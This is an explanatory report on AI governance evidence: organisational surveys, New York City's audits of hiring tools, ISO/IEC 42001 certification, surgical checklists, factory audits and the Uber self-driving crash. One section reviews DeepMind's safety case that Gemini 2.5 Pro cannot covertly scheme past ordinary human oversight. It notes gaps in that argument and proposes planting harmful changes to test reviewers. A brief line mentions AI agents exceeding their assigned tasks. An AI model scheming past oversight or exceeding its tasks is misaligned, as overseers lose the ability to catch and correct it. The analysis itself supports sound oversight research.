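Meanwhile, attacks on an AI model or application affected 21% of the organisations, up from 13%. Incidents involving "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval, affected 43%, up from 20%. An approval process does little about shadow AI, because staff who use an unapproved tool have skipped it. Such tools have to be searched for, for example in network records or expense claims, but only 29% of the organisations regularly audited for them.

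The weakest area was access control, which limits who and what can use a model and its data. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls on their AI. IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) reported 97% the previous year. Of all organisations in the 2026 study, 40% used access controls on AI models and data.

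### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies agree on more than their headlines suggest. In both, fewer organisations than before had no policy at all.

| | Stanford HAI and McKinsey | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | About 500, from many industries | 602 that had suffered a data breach |
| Kind of policy | Responsible AI | Managing AI and detecting unapproved use |
| No policy at all | 24%, then 11% | 41%, then 35% |
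| Policy still in development | No separate answer | 22%, then 33% |
| Finished policy | No separate answer | 37%, then 32% |

News reports tend to combine IBM's first two categories. For example, Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) reports that the share of organisations without AI governance rose from 63% to 68%. This combined share rose only because more organisations had a policy in draft. A respondent to Stanford HAI's survey whose organisation had a draft policy might well not have ticked "have not implemented", especially if staff were already using parts of it.

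The two studies also cover different kinds of organisation. Suppose 80 of every 100 banks have an AI policy, and that 10% of the banks with a policy suffer a breach in a year, compared with 20% of the banks without one. Eight of the 12 breached banks would then have a policy, or 67%, compared with 80% of all banks. This could happen even if the policies prevented no breaches, because banks that write policies may have better security staff.

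IBM's sample might also have skewed the result in the opposite direction. ComplexDiscovery points out that the Ponemon Institute chose organisations by judgement and considers its sample biased towards those with mature security and privacy programmes. The institute also did not test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that agreed. Nobody can therefore tell whether 32% is above or below the figure for organisations in general, or by how much.

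The yearly changes need similar caution, because each edition of IBM's study uses a new sample. Even with two random samples of about 600, the fall in finished policies from 37% to 32% could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of about ten points to no change. The fall in approval processes from 45% to 38% would be harder to attribute to chance. But the samples are not random. The five declines are also probably not independent evidence, because an organisation with no AI programme is likely to lack all five controls.

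A survey that follows the same organisations would avoid much of this problem. Tinkoff and colleagues used the 552 respondents who took part in both 2025 and 2026 to check that changes in their employment results did not come from a change in the sample. The same approach would show whether organisations are abandoning AI controls or IBM happened to study different organisations.

The surveys also differ in who answered. McKinsey's respondents often run the programmes they described, so they had some reason to describe them favourably. IBM's participants had just been through a breach, which tends to expose missing controls. It seems likely that AI policies are becoming more common, many are unfinished, and organisations have fewer working controls than policies.

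### Do the controls pay off?

Consultancies and technology companies often use such surveys to argue that AI controls are good for business. McKinsey calls spending on responsible AI "a key enabler of sustained value creation". It found that organisations investing at least $25 million had higher maturity scores and were much more likely to earn over 5% of their operating profit from AI.

Company size could explain both. Among companies with revenue of $30 billion or more, 41% expected to spend at least $25 million on responsible AI, while most companies with revenue below $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. Companies that already earn a lot from AI may also spend more on governance because they have more money for it and more to lose from a scandal.

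Evidence on incidents relates more directly to harm, but it is hard to interpret. In the second round of the AI Index survey, 25% of respondents said their policies had reduced the number of AI incidents, up from 17%. Part of the rise occurred because more organisations had a policy, but even among those that did, the share rose from about 22% to 28%.

The 25% is also difficult to reconcile with the survey's own count of incidents. Only 8% of organisations reported an incident in each round, so if the two rounds represent the same kinds of organisation, no more than about 16% had one in at least one of the two years. Many of the 25% must therefore have been thinking of something else. They may have had smaller mishaps in mind, because the survey counted only incidents that harmed people, property, rights or critical infrastructure. They may also have been comparing with earlier years, or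 have assumed that the policy worked.

In the same survey, the share of organisations with three to five incidents, among those that had any, rose from 30% to 50%. This doesn't show that policies fail, because only about 40 organisations (8% of 500) had incidents, and the rise amounts to roughly eight of them. If a similar number had incidents in the first round, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from about −1 to 41 percentage points. The share with ten or more incidents fell from 11% to 8%. Organisations with incidents had an average of about four in both rounds, taking the middle of each range and counting ten for the top group.

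More reported incidents can be a sign of better control. Suppose the bank starts checking a monthly sample of loan files and finds four cases of unlawful discrimination. Without the sample, it might have learned of only one, from a complaint. The check has quadrupled the count although the loan tool is no worse, and the bank can now repair the damage. Organisations also write policies in response to incidents, which can make the policies look as if they caused the incidents.

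The share of respondents who rated their organisation's handling of incidents "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%. These are again about 40 organisations rating themselves, so the fall could reflect worse handling, higher standards or chance.

**Maturity scores.** McKinsey reports an average score of 2.6 for organisations that gave responsibility for AI to a dedicated governance role or to internal audit and ethics, compared with 1.8 for those with no clear owner, and concludes that explicit ownership is important. However, governance is one of the five areas that make up the score, so appointing an owner probably raises the score directly. If the five areas count equally, a bank that moved from level 1 to level 4 in governance alone would gain 0.6 points, three quarters of the difference, even if its AI loan tool made as many mistakes as before.

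The comparison also leaves out most organisations. Given the overall average of 2.3, organisations where security, compliance or another department owns AI governance must average about 2.2. The apparent benefit of having just any owner is therefore about half what the figures of 2.6 and 1.8 suggest. Only about 25 organisations had no owner.

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners, one of them at a retail bank, about using AI in software development. Two of the researchers had previously published a five-level maturity model, but the group concluded from the interviews that a single scale hid too much. They now describe organisations along eight dimensions, including how much authority the AI has, how well the organisation can trace what the AI did, and how people oversee it.

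In Bosch and colleagues' model, controls need to fit the authority that the AI has, so a higher level is not automatically better. Light controls could be enough for a bank whose tool only sorts files into folders. A bank whose tool grants loans overnight could score higher on every control and still be in more danger. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test. It explains why two organisations with a score of 2.3 may have little in common.

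IBM's study estimates the cost of each breach and compares organisations with and without 30 factors. Breaches cost organisations with identity and access management, the systems that control who can log in to what, about $226,000 (4.5%) less than the average of $4.99 million. Organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security had average costs of $4 million, compared with $5.93 million for those that used none. IBM describes this $1.93 million difference as a saving from the technology. As ComplexDiscovery notes, the study did not adjust for the general quality of each organisation's security, so the difference may arise because well-run companies both buy these tools and contain breaches faster. IBM sells such products and advertises its data security software on the page that reports the saving.

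**Access controls.** The finding that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls is more interesting than the cost estimates. About 126 of the 602 organisations had such a breach, and only about 10 of those (8%) had proper access controls. Since 40% of all the organisations had these controls, roughly 231 of the other 476 (49%) must have had them. The difference between 8% and 49% is very large for a survey of this kind.

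Some of the difference could come from hindsight, because an organisation that has just suffered an attack on its AI knows that its controls were inadequate, while one that has not may count weak controls as adequate. The two figures may also rest on slightly different questions. But even if half of the 231 would have failed under attack, 24% of the unaffected organisations would still have had working controls, three times the share among those affected. The study can't show how many breaches access controls prevent, because it left out every organisation that prevented all of them, but it is better evidence for a technical control than either study offers for policies or named owners.

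The wording of a survey question can produce a favourable result by itself. PwC (2025) presents a chart of "business outcomes enabled by Responsible AI", based on answers from 310 US business leaders. PwC had asked them what they thought were the biggest benefits organisations *can* gain from responsible AI and AI governance, so respondents could select several benefits even if their own companies had gained none. The AI Index survey included less favourable answer options. In its second round, 20% of respondents reported no significant effect from their policies, and 16% said the policies had made them slower to bring products to market.

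### Policies and roles day to day

Interviews can show what happens to a control after it is introduced, but not how common it is. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who develop AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 relied mainly on interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two used controlled experiments. The studies therefore provide a lot of evidence about what staff find difficult, but almost none about which controls reduce harm.

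The surveys and interviews document some progress. In the earlier studies, up to about 2022, many participants said their work had never included testing an AI system for unfair treatment of different groups. Where such tests happened, individual enthusiasts often ran them, sometimes after a public complaint. More recent studies describe dedicated staff, regular procedures and formal internal policies. Some companies count good documentation towards employees' performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that AI ethics had become more important in the meantime. Few other studies followed the same people over time.

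More than 120 of the 161 studies found that staff lacked expertise, including staff whose job was responsible AI. In one study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded a person's sex, which often fails because other details, such as part-time work, can reveal it. In another, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. If the bank's analyst did this with ten measures and the loan tool passed seven, the report could look reassuring even if the three it failed were the ones that mattered for lending.

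In the AI Index survey, respondents named gaps in knowledge and training more often than any other main obstacle to responsible AI (59%, up from 51%). In IBM's study, the share of organisations that trained staff on AI risks fell.

**Weak authority.** More than 120 studies also mentioned a lack of organisational support. Teams that check AI often have to work in whatever time the product team leaves before launch, so they test only superficially. Some companies have review boards for algorithms, but Deng and colleagues report that these are still rare and often lack clear authority, money or a fixed place in the development process. In finance and other regulated industries, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement without assigning anyone who knew how to do it. Such a company could truthfully say in a survey that it had a policy, a process and a person responsible for fairness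 testing.

Small companies have particular trouble with AI governance. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a start-up where one AI governance officer had been working alone to translate legal requirements for the engineers, largely unseen by colleagues. A workshop made this work more visible and gave others a share in it, but it created no extra time, and the officer kept final responsibility for compliance. Afterwards, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance competes with improving the product for limited time and resources.

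Senior managers and practitioners may view executive leadership differently. Only 14% of respondents in the AI Index survey named a lack of executive support as a main obstacle, but many of the practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described a lack of ethical leadership and guidance, particularly among executives. The survey's respondents included people who make investment decisions about AI, who are unlikely to name themselves as an obstacle.

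**Symbolic compliance.** In their review, Deng and colleagues warn that new roles and documents can satisfy a regulator without changing any decision. They compare this with US anti-discrimination law, which led employers to expand their personnel departments. Courts came to treat the employers' procedures as evidence of good conduct, even where practices had not changed. Practitioners in several studies feared that lack of time was turning their own checks into box-ticking. But the review also found that regulation, even when only expected, was one of staff's best arguments for getting money and people. Regulation may therefore add real capacity as well as empty paperwork, depending on what the regulator asks to see.

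These complaints deserve some caution. Researchers mostly interview people who work on responsible AI or care about it, and such people have reason to consider the work underfunded. A product manager at the same company might disagree. The figure of 120 studies is the number of studies that mention a problem, so it doesn't measure what share of companies have it. Only nine studies included participants from Asia, and few looked at generative AI. All nine reviewers had written studies of this kind, and five work at Microsoft Research. Even so, interviewers have heard about the same two problems for six years, at many companies and in many countries.

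### Public bodies after approval

Government agencies often have strong controls before a system goes into use and weak ones afterwards. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. Data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility each had their own unit or officer, often with the power to veto a project, but AI usually had no equivalent. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI specifically.

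Events such as a new project, a new kind of data or a new feature prompted the units to get involved. Once they had approved a system, the officials generally did not regard governance as a continuing task. If the bank worked this way, its compliance team would examine the loan tool before launch and again if the software company added a feature. But nothing would prompt the team to check the tool if it slowly became less accurate because a recession had changed who repays. ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act both require continued monitoring for this reason.

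Officials also described the relationship between project teams and compliance units as adversarial, with long rounds of changes before a project was approved. Some said that teams cut down their plans before showing them to the units, which would therefore not know what had been removed. This might be helpful if the teams dropped the riskiest parts, or harmful if they dropped useful ones.

AI agents make control by approval harder because an agent that works across several departments' databases can take more actions in an hour than a compliance unit could review in a week. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments using an agent will have to do much of the oversight themselves, with some central supervision. But the officials said that staff outside the digital units had few technical skills and heavy workloads, and saw overseeing an imperfect tool as one more burden. Overseers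 are more likely to miss errors in these conditions.

Staff sometimes use AI without waiting for approval. A manager at a national ministry told Bosch and colleagues that 94% of its staff used generative AI every day while the ministry was still writing its policies. In IBM's terms, this ministry would have a policy in development.

Some agencies had steering teams that brought different units together from the start and included compliance experts in managing the project. Officials who had worked in these teams reported more successful projects and fewer conflicts over approval. Six interviews can't establish that the teams were the cause, particularly as all six officials came from a course on AI that one of the researchers coordinated. Agencies with cooperative staff may also find it easier to set up such teams. It would cost the bank little to put a compliance officer on the loan tool's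 project team, keep that person there after launch, and set a fixed date each quarter for comparing the tool's recommendations with repayments.

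## Audits, certificates and lessons from older management systems

Organisations describe their own controls in surveys, but an outside auditor can ask to see the evidence. New York City was the first place to require independent audits of commercial AI tools, and researchers and state auditors have since examined how the rule works in practice.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. Employers that use it must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

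Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool recommends 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.75. A rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city sets no minimum. The audit doesn't measure accuracy, so a tool that picked candidates at random would get a very good result, with ratios close to 1.

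For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Among 391 employers, the researchers found 18 that had posted an audit report and 13 that had posted a notice for candidates, including 11 that had posted both. The share with audits was similar among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, where 14 (5%) had posted one. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that a crowd-sourced tracker showed 25 companies with audits by September 2024.

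These poor numbers don't prove that employers broke the law. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, such as a person's judgement. If the bank's recruiters treat a software ranking of job applicants as one of five equal factors, the bank needs no audit, but it would need one if they gave the same ranking the most weight. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets any of these conditions, and outsiders can't check. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where a missing audit could mean a violation, an exempt tool or no tool at all.

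The rule also lets an employer use a claim of human oversight to avoid the audit. The employer can say that its recruiters decide for themselves, and nobody tests whether they do. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, a change in behaviour that a count of audits would not show.

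Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial reason not to post a bad result. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a lawsuit for much more. Employers also left out a fifth of the ratios because the group made up less than 2% of the data, which the city's rules allow.

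The city also leaves much of the method to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists the auditor's choices: how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can exclude some historical data, such as data from a particular period, if they disclose the choice. So two honest auditors could publish different ratios for the same tool.

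In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the independence of the companies' auditors and about the data.

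If all 17 were real violations, the city's reviewers caught about 6% of them. Some may be harmless, and one company may account for several. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison doesn't show what inspectors would find at employers that had published nothing.

The city mostly waited for complaints, but when auditors phoned its helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, who write for a firm that sells AI audits, reports that staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The department had a formal workbook for investigations and could consult the city's technology office, but made little use of either.

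Six months before the review came out, the department's commissioner told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints, was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources for the job (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). A lack of complaints is poor evidence of compliance here. Applicants rarely know how much weight an employer gave to a tool, and if three quarters of complaints never reach the department, it will receive only ten of every 40.

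The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better complaint handling, closer reviews of published audits and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the state auditors had found. This may have been realistic given its budget, but an employer that publishes nothing and attracts no complaints still faces about the same risk of enforcement as before.

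*Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. More capacity should help, but only repeating the Comptroller's exercise would show whether the city now finds more than one problem in 17.

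Even perfect enforcement would have a fairly narrow effect. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the official page on the law, lists three failures that people can report: no audit, no published summary and no notice. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.5 for its tool can still comply with this law, though it might be breaking others. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or just made it harder to monitor.

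The city depends on self-reporting for its own AI too. City & State (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the latest annual list of city agencies' algorithmic tools was the longest so far. That could mean more complete reporting or more tools.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Auditors who certify an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, get much better access than New York's researchers had, because the organisation has invited them. *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025) describes the process from the viewpoint of a manager at a certification firm.

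The first stage takes a day or two. The auditor reads the policies and other documents and judges whether the system is ready for a full audit. At the bank, the auditor would check for an AI policy, a risk assessment for the loan tool and a procedure for the loan officers. The second stage usually takes one to three weeks, depending on how much of the organisation the certificate will cover. The auditor interviews staff, watches them work and collects evidence that the controls operate. If loan officers are supposed to record a reason for every override, the auditor can ask to see the reasons.

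The bank gets its certificate once it has dealt with any failures the auditor found. The yearly surveillance audits are shorter and cover a sample of the controls. When the certificate runs out after three years, the bank needs another full audit.

The first stage of the audit mainly tests whether controls exist, and the second tests whether they operate. The process does not require the auditor to measure the third level of success, which is how much harm the controls prevent. A certified bank has shown that its officers review loans as its procedure describes. The auditor does not have to plant bad recommendations in the queue and count how many the officers catch, or compare the tool's predictions with repayments. If the bank's own tests show that officers catch 15% of bad recommendations, the auditor can confirm that the bank ran the tests, reported them to management and decided what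 to do, but the bank could still decide that 15% is acceptable.

Even when auditors test whether a control operates in practice, sampling limits what they can find. If officers approve 5% of loans without opening the file, a random sample of 25 files has a 28% chance of containing none of the unread ones. If the sample does contain one, the auditor will notice only if the software logs when an officer opens a file.

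Anyone relying on a certificate should check what it covers and whether the firm that issued it is accredited. A bank could certify the management system around its customer service chatbot and leave out its loan tool. For a certification firm to be accredited, an outside body reviews its methods and its auditors' competence, watches it carry out an audit, and repeats the assessment every year. An unaccredited firm can issue a certificate without these checks. Sigman reports that, before the final draft of the standard had come out, one organisation claimed to be the first with a certificate.

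There seems to be no reliable total yet for the number of organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The usual source for such figures is the ISO Survey. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives its totals for 16 standards, including 1,474,118 certificates for quality management (ISO 9001) and 96,709 for information security (ISO/IEC 27001), but ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them. Counts from certification firms cover only their own clients. In the AI Index survey, 36% of organisations named ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence, but they do not necessarily hold a certificate.

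A total could also combine organisations that were required to get certified with those that volunteered. Sigman mentions that Microsoft requires certification from some suppliers whose AI uses it considers high-risk. These suppliers may differ a lot from organisations that volunteered because they already managed AI well, so any later comparison of certified and uncertified companies would have to treat the two certified groups separately.

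### DeepMind's assumption about ordinary oversight

Outsiders can also examine an organisation's argument that its controls are good enough. In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind published one for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, arguing that the model was incapable of causing severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

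Part of the argument depends on human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that people working under the company's ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. An AI model under comparable oversight would therefore need the same skill to cause such harm, and DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have it.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) looked for the evidence that DeepMind had labelled "threat modelling and examples" for the first step. They found no formal threat model, worked example, case study or data, only a short paragraph saying that oversight of employees had historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled saboteurs. They called this "an intuitive analogy". DeepMind also did not specify what the oversight consists of,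 such as who reviews the model's work and how much of it they read.

The analogy has gaps, since an AI model can work faster than an employee and produce more than anyone can review. Many copies can also make the same mistake at once, whereas employees' mistakes vary more. The reviewers add that the people checking the work suffer from automation bias, fatigue and time pressure, all of which experiments and field reports have documented.

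Their counterexamples are less convincing. They cite the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and an erroneous software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Both were accidents, while DeepMind's claim concerns deliberate sabotage. The incidents do show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks without anybody hiding it. Barrett and colleagues define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss falls short of that, but the CrowdStrike update caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

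The objection holds even without the examples, because DeepMind was the one making the claim. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the review's main text reports no answer on this point. DeepMind had acknowledged several related weaknesses in the original safety case. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research. The gap would be much more serious in a real decision.

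A company could gather evidence by having trusted staff put harmful changes that look harmless into the normal review queue, and measuring how many the reviewers stop. The test would run in a copy of the system, where the changes could do no damage. If reviewers stopped 60% of them, the claim that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm would need much more support.

### Surgical checklists on paper and in use

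None of these outside checks tracked harm over several years, and there is very little long-run data on AI review cycles. Older fields have more of this data. Surgery is a useful comparison because hospitals introduced a simple written control, the surgical safety checklist, and then counted deaths.

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, staff confirm the patient's identity and check whether antibiotics have been given. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries and published the results in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009). Ontario later introduced checklists across the province. In *Introduction of Surgical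 Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues examined the effect at 101 hospitals.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before the checklist | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

Both studies used a before-and-after design, which compares results in the same places before and after a change. This design is cheap to run, but by itself it can't separate the checklist's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time, such as a new head of surgery or healthier patients. The Ontario researchers adjusted their figures for differences between patients.

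The two results differ by more than chance can explain. The odds of death fell by nearly half in the eight hospitals, but by an estimated 9% in Ontario, where the 95% confidence interval ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. So the checklist may have helped a little in Ontario, but far less than in the first study.

One likely reason is that the eight hospitals had agreed to take part in a study, with local leaders who wanted the checklist to work and researchers who helped introduce it. Ontario's figures included hospitals that adopted the checklist because they had to. Patients in Ontario were also less likely to die before the checklist was introduced, which left less room for improvement.

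Another possible explanation is how teams used the checklist. Even in the eight hospitals, the share of patients who received all six safety steps that researchers tracked rose only from 34% to 57%. Ontario's hospitals reported that their teams used the checklist in almost every operation, but a team can tick all 19 boxes without its members talking to each other. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the checklist had probably failed there because many teams weren't really using it.

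A Dutch study seems to support this. Van Klei, Hoff and colleagues, in *Effects of the Introduction of the WHO "Surgical Safety Checklist" on In-Hospital Mortality* (2012), followed more than 25,000 patients at one hospital. The odds of death were 56% lower than before the checklist's introduction when teams completed all of it, but did not improve when they completed only part of it or none. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because teams are more likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when patients are also more likely to die. The researchers adjusted for such differences but can't have captured all of them.

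Differences in measurement may explain some of the gap in complications. In the first study, staff collected data on each patient specifically for the research. The Ontario study used administrative records, which can miss minor complications. But deaths are much harder to miss, and the two studies' results also differ on deaths.

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues used a better design in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015). Five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist one after another, in random order. The researchers could compare specialties already using it with those still waiting, which let them separate its effect from other changes over the same period. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that drop could have been due to chance.

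Together, the studies suggest that the checklist can prevent harm when teams use it properly, but that ordering hospitals to adopt it does not ensure that they do. Ontario's health ministry could learn very little from records showing near-universal use.

### Certified and uncertified firms

Factories have held certificates for quality and environmental management since the 1990s, long enough for researchers to study what happened to injuries and pollution after certification. Well-run factories are more likely to seek certification, so comparing certified factories with all the others would be misleading. Researchers often use a matched design, in which they pair each certified factory with an uncertified one in the same industry with a similar size and record, and compare how the two change.

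Suppose injuries fall from 10 to 7 per 100 workers at certified factories, and from 10 to 8 at matched factories without certificates. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the certificate prevented three injuries per 100 workers. The matched comparison would suggest that it prevented one, since the other two would probably have been avoided anyway. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe. If a new manager who cares about safety improves it and also applies for the certificate, researchers will mistakenly attribute the manager's improvements to the certificate.

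*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched companies in California that had adopted ISO 9001 with others that had not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were more likely to survive and grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Even a small effect on injuries is interesting because ISO 9001 concerns product quality rather than safety. However, the fall could also be because better managers adopt more standards.

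Results on pollution are mixed. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that US facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, reduced their emissions more than comparable uncertified facilities. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's own programme, improved more slowly than non-members. ISO 14001 certification requires outside audits, which Responsible Care did not require at the time. This could explain the difference, but the two schemes also attracted different companies.

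Random assignment avoids the bias that arises when workplaces volunteer for checks. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used inspections that California's workplace safety regulator had assigned at random. It compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but weren't inspected. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. Inspectors can impose fines, so the result doesn't prove that certification audits would do the same. But it shows that an outside check can reduce harm, which no one has shown for AI.

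*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that is useful for anyone designing AI audits. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

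The researchers changed the audits for a randomly chosen group of plants. Each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and a second team repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

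Employers in New York and companies seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. Accreditation gives certification firms a reason to be careful, and they may well be more honest than Gujarat's auditors were. Someone could test this by sending a second, independently paid auditor to a random sample of certified organisations.

### What carries over to AI

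The difference between having a control and using it almost certainly applies to AI too. A loan officer can click "approve" without reviewing the application, just as a surgical team can tick a box without doing the check. This is easier to detect with AI systems, because a paper checklist shows only the tick, whereas software can log whether the officer opened the payslip and for how long, though not whether the officer was thinking about it.

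The research designs carry over as well. The bank could introduce a new review procedure in five regions, one after another in random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did. Managers may accept this more readily than leaving out half the regions, because every region would eventually get the procedure. At each step, the bank could compare the share of planted errors caught in each region.

The size of these effects does not carry over to AI oversight. Surgeons already knew that antibiotics and counting sponges prevent harm, so the checklist only had to make sure that teams did these things. There is much less agreement about which steps make an overseer of AI effective, so people could follow a checklist fully and still not improve oversight.

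Harm from AI is also harder to count. Hospitals record deaths, and inspectors can measure emissions from a factory chimney, but nobody automatically records when a bank wrongly refuses a loan or an employer overlooks the best candidate. Without an independent count, AI auditors have to rely heavily on the organisation's own records, which could lead to problems like those in Gujarat.

Software can also change more often than factory equipment. A factory's equipment may stay the same for years, so an annual audit describes it reasonably well, but a software company can update a loan tool the week after the auditor leaves. The certificate would remain valid until at least the next surveillance visit, up to a year later. In a year, a bank with ten officers who each read 84 files a day would process about 200,000 applications with a model that no outsider had looked at.

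## Investigations of incidents

Incident investigators start with a harm and work back through the controls that should have prevented it. They can often learn what auditors and survey researchers cannot, such as who knew about a fault and whether those people had the power to stop the system. The best-documented cases involve a self-driving test car, a welfare scheme and, in 2026, several AI agents that went beyond their assigned tasks.

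### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. In Baum and Laux's terms, the operator was a "switch", because the car kept going unless she acted.

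The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, took 20 months to complete its inquiry. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator. The operator was looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

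Uber had weakened or neglected several other controls. It had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The operator could brake, but only Uber's managers could restore the second operator or Volvo's braking system.

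The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the collision. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective supervision of operators and its lack of measures against "automation complacency", the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that seldom fails. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of such tests. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

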